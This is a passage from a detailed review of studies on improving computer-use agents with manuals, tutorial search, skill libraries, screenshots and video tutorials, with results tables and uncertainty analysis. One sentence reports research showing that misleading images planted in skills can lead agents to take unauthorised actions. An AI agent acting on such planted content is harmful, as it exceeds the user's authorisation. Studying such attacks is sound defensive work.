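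| After training | 14.89% | 34.04% |

The figures with neither plans nor training (14.47%) and with both (34.04%) are averages of five runs. The other two come from single runs, so they are much less certain. The five runs without plans or training had a standard deviation of 6.45 points, and the single run with plans alone is less than two standard deviations above their average. The total gain of about 20 points is well supported, but it is uncertain how much of it came from plans and how much from training.

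Training seems to have made almost no difference when the agent had to work without a plan. The agent always had a plan during training, so it may have learned to carry out plans better without learning where Calc's commands are. A developer who expects such training to teach the model what the manual says may be disappointed.

The manual's share of the gain is also unclear, because the planner is nearly four times the size of the agent and may already know a lot about spreadsheets. Yoon and colleagues tested the trained agent with different sections of the manual, using one run for each alternative:

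| Sections given to the planner | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The five closest matches | 34.04% |
| The ten closest matches | 25.53% |
| Only the closest match | 25.53% |
| Five random sections | 27.66% |
| The sixth to tenth closest matches | 14.89% |

The agent completed only three fewer tasks with random sections than with the best matches. Random sections should be nearly useless, so this suggests that much of the benefit comes from the planner's own knowledge. The sixth to tenth matches gave no benefit, perhaps because a section on almost the right topic is more misleading than an unrelated one. Each setup was run only once on the 47 tasks, so some of this pattern could be chance. Plans written without a manual for all 47 tasks would show more clearly how much the planner's own knowledge contributes, but the paper reports such a plan only for the Ctrl+1 example.

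#### Results on Slack and other applications

Across five applications in OSWorld, the full system raised UI-TARS-1.5's success rate from 36.8% to 47.3% and EvoCUA's from 47.5% to 53.7%. The gains were larger on 30 new tasks in Slack, a workplace messaging app, where UI-TARS-1.5 went from 26.7% to 49.3% and EvoCUA from 32.7% to 51.3%. Slack is missing from several common tests of computer-use agents, so the models had probably seen less of it in training and had more to gain.

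An AI judge scored the Slack tasks based on the last five screenshots, with no automatic check of the final state. The trained UI-TARS-1.5 agent's results also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 11.9 points over five runs. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

These gains don't make a small model as good as a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, now an old model, completed 66% of the Calc tasks without MAGE, while the best result with MAGE was 37%. The method is most relevant to someone who has to use a small model, perhaps because the data can't leave the company. Yoon and colleagues didn't test whether a manual helps a frontier model.

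Training UI-TARS-1.5 for one application cost an average of $37.83 in model calls and took an average of 46.6 hours on three Nvidia H100 GPUs. Slack was the cheapest at $15.99 and took 37 hours, while Calc cost $79.80 and took 95 hours. These averages exclude the code editor VS Code, which cost $91.25 and took 108 hours on six less powerful GPUs. Using plans without training avoids nearly all of this expense and time, and adding a new manual then mostly requires re-indexing its sections.

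### Searching for a tutorial during the task

An agent can also look for help when it gets stuck, so nobody has to collect a manual in advance. *Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes VLAA-GUI, an agent that can choose to search just as it can choose to click. It writes a "How to" question, and a second model with web access returns a short text tutorial, so the agent doesn't have to open a browser and find the answer on a page. The tutorial stays in the agent's context for the remaining steps.

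In one OSWorld task, VLAA-GUI had to make the slide number red in a LibreOffice Impress presentation. It changed the colour on one master slide, which is a template for other slides, and tried to finish. A checking model rejected the result because the number was still grey. The agent then searched, learned that a presentation can have several master slides that each need the change, and found and changed the second one. The checker rejected the work again because the file was unsaved, so the agent saved it.

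Han and colleagues measured the value of search by removing it from the full agent.

| Test and model | Step limit | With search | Without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 71.1% | 68.9% |
| OSWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 71.7% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld, Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 63.1% | 62.5% |
| OSWorld, Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 68.8% | 65.8% |
| WindowsAgentArena, Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 60.4% | 49.4% |
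| WindowsAgentArena, Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 61.0% | 53.9% |

Each of the four differences on OSWorld is small enough that it could be due to chance, though search scored higher in all four. The 11-point difference on WindowsAgentArena, a set of 154 Windows tasks, amounts to 17 tasks and is more convincing.

Search can lower an agent's success rate when the agent has few steps, because each search uses one. On OSWorld with a 15-step limit, search lowered Gemini 3 Flash's success rate by 9.7 points. With 100 steps, search can reduce the total number of actions. On a set of 60 tasks, adding search to a basic version of the agent reduced the average from 16.8 to 12.7. The recorded cost per task rose from about $0.14 to $0.23, though the cost records are incomplete.

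The main weakness of this approach is that the agent has to detect when it needs help. An agent that relies on a wrong memory, as GPT-5 did with Word's comment command in the diary study, has no reason to search until something fails.

### Building a skill library by hand

A team can also write the procedures itself. *CUA-Skill* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that researchers at Microsoft built this way for Windows software such as Word, File Explorer and Chrome. The paper's main table lists 478 skills, although its text gives 452. Each skill does one small thing, such as renaming a spreadsheet tab, and takes about four basic actions on average.

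A skill specifies the application, the user's intention, the values to fill in and one or more ways of carrying it out. To follow the skill for setting a font colour in PowerPoint, the agent presses Alt+H, F and C to open the colour menu, then clicks the chosen colour. Only the click requires grounding, which means locating the target on the screen. A skill can also have branches for different layouts or dialogs, and the agent takes the one that matches the current screen.

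At each stage of a task, the agent searches the library, picks a skill and fills in the details for the task. If no skill fits, it can use ordinary clicks and keystrokes. On 153 WindowsAgentArena tasks, the library raised the success rate of GPT-5 from 34.6% to 50.3%, GPT-4o from 19.6% to 28.1%, and Qwen3-VL-32B, a smaller open model, from 6.5% to 11.8%. GPT-5, the strongest model, gained the most percentage points, but it still needed to reason. With the library and minimal reasoning, it scored only 33.3%.

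An agent with reliable skills can still fail to finish a task. Chen and colleagues also tested the skills on about 1,000 artificial tasks in which the sequence of skills and the values for the blanks were already known. The success rate was 76.4% overall and 100% for Excel. But on the Excel tasks in WindowsAgentArena, where the agent had to choose the skills itself, it completed only 6 of 24. The library has 18 Excel skills, so some failures may be due to missing skills and others to poor choices.

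These results aren't directly comparable with VLAA-GUI's 60.4% because the models and some of the software are different. For the office tasks, Han and colleagues list LibreOffice, while Chen and colleagues list Word and Excel.

Chen and colleagues don't say how long the library took to write. If each skill needed an hour of writing and testing, 478 skills would take one person about 12 working weeks. The agent used only 117 different skills in the whole benchmark, so a team could probably start with the few dozen procedures that its users need most.

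### How manuals bring in version drift

All four approaches can give an agent correct instructions for the wrong version. MAGE is a clear example because Yoon and colleagues list the guides they used. *OSWorld* (2024), which introduced the test, lists LibreOffice 7.3.7.2 as the installed version. GIMP 3.0 came out in March 2025, about a year after that paper, so the test machines have an older version unless someone has upgraded them.

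| Application | Version in the guide | Version in OSWorld | Gain for UI-TARS-1.5 | Gain for EvoCUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calc | 7.1 | 7.3.7.2 | 19.6 points | 4.3 points |
| Impress | 7.6 | 7.3.7.2 | 7.2 points | 9.3 points |
| Writer | 7.3 | 7.3.7.2 | 3.5 points | 4.3 points |
| GIMP | 3.2 | Probably older than 3.0 | 6.9 points | 1.5 points |

Only the Writer guide matches the installed release series. The Calc guide covers an older series, and the Impress guide covers a newer one. A guide that is too new can be as wrong as an outdated one, because it may name a command that the installed version doesn't have.

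It is unclear from the gains whether the mismatches mattered. Writer, whose guide matched, had one of the smaller gains, but the applications also differ in their tasks and in how much the models had already learned about them.

Yoon and colleagues didn't measure the effect of these mismatches, but they did replace the 2021 Calc guide with one from 2010, for LibreOffice 3.3. The success rate fell from 34.04% to 25.53%, a difference of four tasks out of 47, and the result with the older guide comes from a single run. Removing a random quarter of the 2021 guide also lowered the rate to 25.53%, so the older guide may have done worse because its steps were wrong, or only because it lacked some topics. A better test would compare the 7.1 guide with one for 7.3 and look separately at the tasks whose steps changed between the two.

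Training in the installed application could help an agent cope with an outdated manual, which is one of the purposes Yoon and colleagues give for it. But if a practice plan is so wrong that every attempt fails, all the rewards are zero and MAGE discards the task. The agent can therefore learn to work around a wrong step only if at least one attempt gets past it.

The other approaches also have weaknesses. VLAA-GUI's instructions tell the agent to ask about one specific action but don't tell it to include the application's version. A hand-written skill can handle a new layout only if its author wrote a branch for it, and Chen and colleagues don't test their library on different versions. Che and colleagues say that their system doesn't filter out outdated guides and that revision only partly repairs the errors these guides cause.

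One reason may be that MMG2Skill's instructions for revising skills give the guide priority over any working method the agent finds that directly contradicts it. If the guide says that New Comment is on the Review tab, but the agent finds it on the Insert tab, the skill would still list the Review tab, and the next attempt would start with the same wrong step. Anyone who adopts this design should let a method that worked in the installed version override the guide, and should record that version in the skill.

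## Testing whether screenshots improve written instructions

An instruction such as "click the dropdown" can leave an agent unsure exactly where to click, and a screenshot might show it. Testing this requires a text-only control, a version of the skill with the same content but no images. In *VISUALSKILL*, Jiang, An and colleagues (2026) built illustrated skills and matching text-only controls for several desktop applications and tested them on 177 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored an average of 0.303 out of 1 with no skill, 0.373 with text alone and 0.456 with text and images.

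The images probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. A quarter of the gap between 0.373 and 0.456 comes from one task.

### An index and a file for each topic

VisualSkill, the system in that study, makes one skill for each application, whereas a related system, MMSkills, makes one for each subtask. Each VisualSkill skill has an index that lists its topics, with a sentence on when to use each one. Every topic has its own folder containing a written guide and its images. The skill for Writer, LibreOffice's word processor, has 19 categories of topics, and the "formatting text" category includes separate guides to formatting characters and paragraphs.

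The agent starts with only the index. When it is unsure about a menu, dialog or icon, it looks for a matching entry and calls a tool named load_topic. The tool returns the guide with each image directly after the sentence that mentions it. The agent can load topics at any point in a task.

In one run, the agent had selected a section title and was trying to make it a heading. It found an index entry about applying paragraph styles and loaded the guide. According to the guide, the style box has two parts, a text field and a separate arrow that opens the list of styles. The agent then clicked the arrow.

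Loading a topic didn't count towards the step limit on most of the tasks. This is more generous than VLAA-GUI, where every search for a tutorial used a step.

### Building the skill in two stages

In the first stage, a model writes a guide to each topic in the table of contents of the application's manual, using the relevant pages and their images. The guide to formatting characters was based on nine pages, containing two screenshots, from the official manual for Writer 7.3. The installed version was 7.3.7, so the manual covered the right release series.

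The second stage adds what a model can learn from the running application, in two ways:

- **Free exploration.** A planning model looks at the opening screen and divides it into eight regions. A separate agent explores each region, clicking the controls, taking screenshots and writing notes.
- **Targeted exploration.** A reviewing model reads failed runs on a set of training tasks and identifies controls that the skill explains badly. Other agents then explore those controls.

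Free exploration revealed details that the manual's images did not show. In Writer's Character dialog, for example, choosing Subscript automatically lowers the text by 8% and shrinks it to 58% of its normal size. The manual's screenshot showed the dialog only in its default state.

Targeted exploration produced the advice about the style box. One training task was to reformat a biology exam, which included turning three section titles into headings. The agent did the formatting but ran out of its 80 steps before saving the file, so it scored zero. It had clicked the text field, tried several ways of selecting its contents, typed the style's name and pressed Enter, instead of opening the list of styles. Three other training runs had also failed to apply heading styles properly. The explorer took a screenshot of the open list, and the system added the screenshot and the shorter method to the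 guide.

Jiang and colleagues estimate that the longer method wasted about 18 actions across the three headings, but their count includes screenshots, which don't use up steps. In the log for one heading, the agent used six steps where two would have been enough, so the method probably wasted closer to 12 steps in total. They don't report whether the agent completed the exam task with the improved skill.

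The added advice also gives the arrow's position in pixels. An update that moved the style box could make those coordinates wrong even if the box looked the same, so appearance drift can still affect a skill with images.

### How close the text-only control is

At each stage, a model uses the source text and images to write two versions of a topic's guide in a single call, one that refers to the images and one that describes them in words. Both versions have the same index and topics. In the guide to formatting characters, the text-only version describes the layout of a sidebar panel in a paragraph, while the illustrated version shows the panel and has less text.

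This is a much better control than deleting the images, which would leave sentences referring to pictures the agent couldn't see. Jiang and colleagues conclude that any difference in scores is due to the images alone. That conclusion is slightly too strong because the wording also differs. If the model described a screenshot badly, the text-only agent might fail for lack of a detail that a better description would have included.

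A further test could give the agent both the full text-only guide and the images. If the images still helped, poor descriptions in the text could not fully explain their benefit. Writing several versions of each pair of guides would show how much the scores depend on how a particular guide is written.

### CUA-World

Of the 177 tasks, 127 come from CUA-World, which Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck created mainly with AI agents and describe in *Gym-Anything* (2026). It contains 12,103 tasks in 200 applications. They chose the applications by using US data on jobs and wages to estimate how much economic activity depends on each one. When they couldn't run a commercial program freely in a test environment, they used the closest free alternative, such as LibreOffice Calc for Excel.

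One AI agent installed each application and loaded it with realistic data, and a second agent checked the work. An agent then wrote roughly five tasks per application while using the software. A cheaper model used these as examples to write roughly 75 more. A final check removed tasks whose starting screen didn't match their description.

The tasks suit a study of missing instructions because they usually state a goal and leave the agent to work out the steps. The checking agents often flagged descriptions that revealed too much. In an example from Aggarwal and colleagues, the original task for Graphite, a monitoring tool, listed the buttons to click. The revised version specifies only which measurement to add to a graph and how to smooth it.

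An AI grader scores each run against a checklist and gives partial credit. It also has information that the agent doesn't. For example, one task is to calculate an operator's total flight time for October 2023 in Aerobridge, a program for managing drones. The grader is given the answer, 135 minutes, and told that the agent should ignore flights by other operators or in other months. A run scores zero if the agent bypasses the application, for example by editing its data files directly.

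The grader agreed with people on 56 of 60 runs (93.3%). This is good enough for comparing averages, but a few wrong scores could change the result for an application with only 16 or 21 tasks. Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that people haven't completed every task from start to finish, so some tasks may be impossible.

Jiang and colleagues checked the tasks for five CUA-World applications by hand before using them. The applications were LibreOffice Writer, LibreOffice Calc, LibreOffice Impress, QGIS (a mapping program) and OpenToonz (an animation program). The researchers kept the training tasks separate from the test tasks. The other 50 tasks come from OSExpert-Eval, a test of long workflows and unfamiliar interfaces introduced in *OSExpert* (2026).

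OSExpert-Eval gives each task either 0 or 1, so an average of 0.5 means that the agent completed half the tasks. CUA-World gives partial credit, so an agent can average 0.5 while completing far fewer. When Aggarwal and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash on the full set of CUA-World test tasks, it averaged 50.1 out of 100 but fully completed only 22.6% of the tasks. The VisualSkill averages combine these two kinds of score, so 0.456 doesn't mean that the agent finished 46% of its tasks.

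### The results in each application

The table gives the average score in each of the study's eight domains, or application groups. "Manual" means a skill from the first stage, and "full" means a skill from both stages.

| Domain | Tasks | No skill | Manual, text | Manual, images | Full, text | Full, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibreOffice (OSExpert-Eval) | 24 | 0.292 | 0.333 | 0.375 | 0.417 | 0.500 |
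| GIMP (OSExpert-Eval) | 6 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Tableau (OSExpert-Eval) | 20 | 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.300 |
| Writer (CUA-World) | 24 | 0.135 | 0.153 | 0.228 | 0.225 | 0.276 |
| Calc (CUA-World) | 38 | 0.512 | 0.603 | 0.585 | 0.620 | 0.656 |
| Impress (CUA-World) | 28 | 0.345 | 0.505 | 0.496 | 0.509 | 0.580 |
| QGIS (CUA-World) | 16 | 0.660 | 0.715 | 0.706 | 0.708 | 0.726 |
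| OpenToonz (CUA-World) | 21 | 0.210 | 0.124 | 0.145 | 0.185 | 0.274 |
| Average of the domains | 177 | 0.303 | 0.344 | 0.363 | 0.373 | 0.456 |

The averages in the last row give every domain equal weight, so one GIMP task counts as much as six Calc tasks. Weighting by the number of tasks avoids this. If domain $d$ has $n_d$ tasks and an average score of $S_d$, the weighted average is

$$\bar S = \frac{\sum_d n_d S_d}{\sum_d n_d}$$

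Each entry in the next table is a domain's average score multiplied by its number of tasks. The totals are sums of the unrounded products.

| Domain | No skill | Full, text | Full, images | Gain from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibreOffice | 7.0 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 2.0 |
| GIMP | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Tableau | 2.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Writer | 3.2 | 5.4 | 6.6 | 1.2 |
| Calc | 19.5 | 23.6 | 24.9 | 1.4 |
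| Impress | 9.7 | 14.3 | 16.2 | 2.0 |
| QGIS | 10.6 | 11.3 | 11.6 | 0.3 |
| OpenToonz | 4.4 | 3.9 | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| Total | 57.3 | 72.4 | 85.2 | 12.7 |
| Total divided by 177 | 0.324 | 0.409 | 0.481 | 0.072 |

By this measure, the text-only skill raised the average by 8.5 points on a 100-point scale, and the images added another 7.2. The images' contribution is a little smaller than the published 8.3 points, mainly because GIMP now has less influence. GIMP's increase from 0.167 to 0.333 reflects only one more completed task, two of the six instead of one.

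#### How much could be chance

The published tables give one score for each condition and don't show how much scores vary between runs. In the MMG2Skill study, scores on 40 desktop tasks typically varied by about three points between runs. Most of the domains here have fewer tasks, so a difference of three or four points in any one of them is weak evidence of a real difference.

The overall pattern is more convincing because, with the full skills, the images helped in all eight domains. If images made no difference and the domains were independent, all eight results would favour the same version less than 1% of the time.

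The size of the effect is uncertain on the OSExpert-Eval tasks. The agent completed 14 of the 50 tasks with text and 20 with images. If it completed six tasks only with images and none only with text, a split that one-sided would happen by chance about 3% of the time. If it completed eight only with images and two only with text, the figure would be about 11%. The published averages don't show which split occurred.

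#### Claims that the table doesn't support

Adding a skill did not always improve the agent's score, although Jiang and colleagues say that any skill did so in every domain. In OpenToonz, the agent scored 0.210 with no skill, 0.124 with the manual's text, 0.145 with the manual's text and images, and 0.185 with the full text-only skill. These drops amount to between about half a task and two tasks out of 21, so they could be due to chance, but they are no evidence that the manual helped. In GIMP, the agent scored exactly the same with three of the four skills as with none.

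The paper also reports that the manual's images beat text alone in five domains and tied in GIMP, but its table shows four wins, three losses and a tie. These images added only 1.9 points on average across the domains.

Most of the benefit from images comes from the second stage. Exploring the application raised the text-only average by 2.9 points and the illustrated average by 9.3. Either the new screenshots showed things that are hard to describe, or the model described them poorly.

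For the three LibreOffice programs in CUA-World, Jiang and colleagues also tested each kind of exploration separately. The average with images was 0.436 after the first stage, 0.462 with free exploration added, 0.453 with targeted exploration added, and 0.504 with both. They conclude that the two kinds of exploration together help more than the sum of their separate gains. But the extra gain amounts to only two or three tasks out of 90, so chance could explain it.

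### What the images supply

Jiang and colleagues looked at cases where the illustrated skill did better and found that images mainly helped the agent find the right control and check whether an action had worked. Because the researchers chose successful cases, their examples suggest how images can help but don't show how often images help or mislead the agent.

#### Finding the right control

Screenshots are useful for icons without labels. A guide can refer to "the brush tool", but a drawing program may have several brush-like icons next to each other. A screenshot shows which one to click.

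Screenshots can also show the agent a dialog or menu that appears only after a click, so it knows what to look for. The agent still needs the steps for getting there, and these are usually clearer as a short menu path than as a picture.

Another difficulty is a small target inside a larger control, such as the arrow beside the text field in Writer's style box. "Click the dropdown" describes the whole box, but only the arrow opens the list.

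In one task, the agent had to save a document. The text-only guide described the button as "Save at the bottom of the dialog". The agent clicked the title bar at the top, and LibreOffice closed. The illustrated guide included a screenshot showing the Save button in the dialog's footer.

Jiang and colleagues blame ambiguous wording, but ambiguity in the phrase "at the bottom" doesn't explain well why the agent clicked at the top. The agent may have understood the instruction but failed to locate the target on the screen, as models often did in the GUI-Primitives test when a target was described by its position. A screenshot could help with either problem, but we can't tell from a single run whether it would have prevented this mistake.

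#### Checking the result

An agent can compare its current screen with an image of the expected result. This matters most when an action fails silently. In Writer, for example, a margin box can appear to accept a number typed with its unit, then reject the value when the agent tries to confirm it. An agent that doesn't check the screen again may continue with the old margin.

Written instructions could also prevent this failure by telling the agent to type only the number and then check that the new value is still there. An image is more useful when the sign of success is a small change in layout that would take several sentences to describe.

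The heading example has both kinds of cue. After the agent applies Heading 1, the style box shows the new name and the status bar changes to "Heading Numbering: Level 1". The explorer's screenshot shows both changes, but a guide could also state them in one sentence.

### When text is enough

Images added little when the task was a short series of clearly specified actions. An agent can follow "Press Ctrl+1" without a picture, and it can follow a menu path using the labels already on the screen. Jiang and colleagues explain the small benefit from the manual's own images by noting that much of the information in a software manual is of this kind.

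The gain was also small in QGIS, where images raised the score from 0.708 to 0.726. The agent scored 0.660 there without any skill, so it may have needed less help.

Xu, An and colleagues (2026) give similar advice in *Agent Skills Should Go Beyond Text*, which comes from a separate project, confusingly called Visual Skill. They recommend using text for anything that words express clearly and images for shapes, positions and boundaries. A screenshot of written instructions, for example, usually adds little to the text.

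Someone adding screenshots to a skill could start with the steps where an agent has clicked the wrong thing or missed a failed action. A tightly cropped screenshot of the right control or the expected result would address those errors without adding an image to every line.

### Making sure the agent sees the images

An agent may ignore images that it has to open one at a time. Using the same illustrated skills, Jiang and colleagues compared load_topic with an ordinary file-reading tool, which required the agent to open the guide and then each image separately.

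On the Writer training tasks, the agent read an average of 0.8 images per task with the ordinary tool and 7.9 with load_topic. It typically last consulted the skill at about step 1.5 with the ordinary tool and step 10.4 with load_topic.

The table compares test scores for the full skills in three applications. The agents with text-only skills also used load_topic.

| Application | Text only | Images as separate files | Images through load_topic |
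|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | 0.225 | 0.236 | 0.276 |
| OpenToonz | 0.185 | 0.246 | 0.274 |
| QGIS | 0.708 | 0.695 | 0.726 |

Scores were about three to four points higher with load_topic than with separate files. The total gain is equivalent to only about two of the 61 tasks, so the evidence that scores improved is much weaker than the evidence that the agent read more images.

The load_topic tool also both delivered more images and kept the agent using the skill for longer. Testing the text-only skill with the ordinary tool would help separate these effects. In OpenToonz, the agent that had to open images separately still scored six points higher than the text-only agent, so some of the benefit may not require many images.

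Loading every image in a topic also makes the model process images that don't matter for its next action. Jiang and colleagues chose this method because models were unreliable at deciding which images they needed.

The researchers tested Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open model, on 117 LibreOffice tasks from OSWorld. The model scored 0.538 with no skill, 0.563 with text and 0.529 with images. Some of its tool calls were malformed, and the researchers suspect that the images had made its context too long.

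Those scores correspond to about 63, 66 and 62 of the 117 tasks, so the difference between text and images could be chance. The test also used only the skills made from manuals, whose images had added little even for Claude Opus 4.6. The result is a reason to check whether a particular model can handle several images at once, but it doesn't show that weaker models can't benefit from screenshots.

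### Adding one image to the same text

A simpler test adds an image and leaves the text unchanged. It measures how much the image helps the agent, whereas the VisualSkill control tests whether words can replace the image. The simpler test is more relevant to someone deciding whether to illustrate existing written instructions.

*TutorialGUI* (Fu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses 169 tasks in six scientific applications to test whether screenshots improve written instructions. Its system makes skills from official tutorials and tries them out in the software. It gives the agent at most two skills per task, each with one image, usually of the screen after the procedure has worked.

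| Model | No skills | Text | Text and images | Gain from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 19.92% | 40.86% | 48.19% | 7.33 points |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 30.36% | 41.59% | 45.32% | 3.73 points |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 9.17% | 21.78% | 24.29% | 2.51 points |

These are average success rates over three runs, with each application weighted equally. The images raised success in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and application, made no difference in three and lowered it in three. The text alone provided most of the benefit for every model. The gains for Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K2.5 suggest that some models may find one well-chosen image easier to use than all the images for a topic.

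Xu and colleagues used an even stricter text control, with the same written rules whether or not the model also got a reference picture. They tested counting objects in pictures and grounding, which means locating controls on a screen. For grounding, adding a general picture of how controls look and where to click raised Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking's accuracy by 2.7 to 2.9 points on three sets of screenshots. On icons, accuracy rose from 88.1% with text alone to 91.1% with the picture. A difference at least that large would arise about 7% of the time if the picture had no effect (p = 0.067). Because the model only had to locate controls, the grounding task didn't measure whether pictures also help a model check results.

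*RESOURCE2SKILL* (2026) also compares skills with and without images, using the same skill selection and retrieval limits. Adding small preview images raised its overall score by 1.9 points, close to the 2.0 points gained from adding executable code.

Fu and colleagues also tested VisualSkill itself. With GPT-5.5, it raised the average success rate on the scientific tasks from 19.92% to 28.63%. This is evidence that VisualSkill can help with a different model and different software, but about three-quarters of the gain came from KAlgebra, a mathematics program, where success rose from 12.90% to 52.69%. Success fell from 25.00% to 10.42% in TeXstudio, an editor for scientific documents. Fu and colleagues didn't test a text-only version of VisualSkill, so these results don't show how much the images contributed.

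None of these studies tested the newest models. In *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 90.8% on 50 OSWorld tasks, even at a low reasoning setting. That leaves little room for a better skill to raise the score. A new comparison of text and images would need harder tasks and should record time and the number of actions as well as success.

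## State images, video tutorials and exploration of the installed application

VisualSkill's most useful screenshots came from exploring the running application, not from the manual. Many manuals have few useful pictures, and many in-house applications have no manual. A developer can instead get procedural knowledge from recordings of people at work, video tutorials, or the application itself.

### Pictures from recorded runs

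Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *MMSkills*, made illustrated skills from OpenCUA, a public collection of recorded computer tasks. Each skill has a short description, a written procedure, a set of state cards and some pictures. A state card covers one moment in the procedure when the agent has to make a decision. It lists:

- when the step applies
- when it doesn't apply
- what to look for on the screen
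- what would confirm that the step worked
- which pictures are available

A card has up to four pictures: the full screen, a close crop of the relevant control, and the screen before and after a change. Nearly all of the 879 cards made for OSWorld have the first two, but only 143 have a before or after picture.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a task in which the agent had to put a chart with a given title on Sheet2 of a spreadsheet. Without a skill, the agent made the chart on Sheet1. With only the written procedure, it kept repeating the steps of the chart wizard and lost track of which sheet was open. With the full skill, it cut the chart, switched to Sheet2, pasted the chart and checked that it was there.

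A model makes the skills in five steps:

1. It groups recordings of similar tasks.
2. It proposes skills for each group, with a start, an end and a condition for completion.
3. It merges duplicates and rejects skills that are too broad.
4. It writes the procedure and plans the state cards without looking at any images.
5. It picks frames from the recordings, crops them and checks the finished skill.

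The pictures come last so that each one supports a particular decision. A full recording would also include every detail of one person's task, most of which would be irrelevant to the next task.

#### Why the agent compares pictures separately

The agent starts a task with the names and short descriptions of a few matching skills. When it requests one, the program opens a temporary context, separate from the main run, and makes two model calls there. In the first call, the model reads the current screenshot and the written cards, then chooses which pictures to load, if any. In the second, it compares those pictures with the live screen and writes a short note on whether the skill applies, what to do next, what to avoid and what should appear. Only this note goes back to the main run.

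This arrangement addresses two problems. Several screenshots take up a lot of the model's context, and a stored screenshot can look so much like the live one that the agent plans its next action from the wrong picture. When Zhang and colleagues put all the cards and pictures directly into the main context, the agents did worse than with no skill. Agents given only the relevant pictures did about as well as with no skill, and those that also used the temporary context did best.

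*MMSkillRisk* (2026) found that deliberately misleading images inside skills can cause agents to take unauthorised actions even while completing the user's task.

#### Results on the desktop

The table gives success rates on 360 OSWorld tasks, with a limit of 20 steps.

| Model | No skill | Written procedure only | Full skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1% | 40.8% | 50.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.7% | 40.3% | 48.0% |
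| Kimi-K2.6 | 35.0% | 39.7% | 46.6% |
| GLM-5V | 28.7% | 36.6% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.3% | 28.6% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 10.8% | 14.9% | 25.4% |

The full skill beat the written procedure by an average of 7.8 points. If one task in five changed outcome between two conditions, chance could produce a difference of up to about 4.6 points, and only GLM-5V's gain over the written procedure falls within that range. The published totals for Gemini 3 Flash with no skill and with the written procedure don't match its scores in individual applications, which imply a total of about 38% for both. Using those figures would make its gain from the full skill over the written procedure slightly larger.

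The middle column is a weaker text-only control than the one in the VisualSkill study because it leaves out the state cards as well as the pictures. The cards are mostly text, so some of the 7.8 points may come from better text instructions rather than the pictures.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B with the cards but without the pictures. Success fell on both OSWorld and a Minecraft test, and it also fell when they removed only the cards. The paper shows these results in a bar chart without exact values, so the pictures' share of the gain is uncertain.

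Judging by the usage records, the words seem to matter a great deal. Qwen3-VL-235B consulted skills about 332 times but loaded only 97 pictures, so it used no picture in at least 70% of consultations. Its success rate was still 10.6 points higher than with the written procedure alone. It also consulted a skill on 65% of tasks, compared with 38% when it had only the procedure, perhaps because the cards made it easier to tell when a skill was relevant. Gemini 3 Flash loaded about one picture per consultation, usually a close crop.

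Skills made from recordings of single applications may not help when a task spans several applications. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on multi-application tasks fell from 32.0% with no skill to 24.1% with the full skills, a loss of about seven tasks out of 93. The other five models improved on these tasks.

The results on macOSWorld, a set of 143 Mac tasks, were also mixed. Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 55.9% to 65.7%, but GLM-5V did equally well with and without the cards and pictures, and Qwen3-VL-8B did not improve with the full skills.

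Zhang and colleagues list the extra model calls as a limitation. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B each consulted skills slightly less than once per task on average, which added about two calls. But with skills, both models took fewer steps on average, down from 13.1 to 11.9 for Gemini 3 Flash and from 15.2 to 9.9 for Qwen3-VL-235B.

### Written notes from video tutorials

YouTube has tutorials for many applications, and a video shows the screens that a written guide might skip. *GUIDE* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds a suitable video for each task and turns it into text. The agent never sees the video or any image from it.

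GUIDE starts with more than 50 video search results. A model reads the subtitles to remove videos that don't demonstrate software, summarise what the rest teach, and rank them by relevance to the task. The subtitles are useful because a title such as "Excel Tips" gives little information about the content. People judged that 77% of the videos chosen this way matched the task directly, compared with 45% of videos picked at random from the same search results.

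GUIDE keeps one or two videos and processes each in three steps:

1. It extracts frames from before and after each visible change. A program called OmniParser lists the controls in each frame.
2. GPT-5.1 compares each pair of consecutive frames, with the nearby subtitles, and works out what the presenter did and why. It drops changes that don't matter, such as an introduction or a stray mouse movement.
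3. The model divides the resulting account into planning notes and grounding notes.

Planning notes list the steps in order and the common mistakes to avoid. Grounding notes describe the appearance, rough position and purpose of up to 15 controls (seven by default). Neither includes pixel coordinates, because the presenter's window may differ from the agent's in size or layout.

When the task is to change an image's contrast in GIMP, the planning notes direct the agent to the Colors menu. Without them, it might try the Image menu, where the command is in other editors. The grounding notes then describe the Contrast slider as a horizontal bar beneath the Brightness slider, so the agent can tell the two apart. If the agent has separate planning and grounding models, each gets its own notes. Otherwise, both sets of notes go into one prompt, which instructs the agent to trust the live screenshot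 when it differs from the video.

#### What the notes add

| Agent | Test | No video | Planning notes | Planning and grounding notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.8 | OSWorld | 37.1% | 43.9% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | OSWorld | 33.9% | 38.9% | 39.7% |
| Agent S3 with GPT-5.2 | OSWorld | 50.2% | Not tested | 54.7% |
| Agent S3 with GPT-5.2 | WindowsAgentArena | 49.0% | Not tested | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | WindowsAgentArena | 31.7% | Not tested | 44.2% |

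Most of the benefit comes from knowing the steps. Adding grounding notes to the planning notes raised the OSWorld score by less than one point, which could easily be chance. With only grounding notes, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 34.3%.

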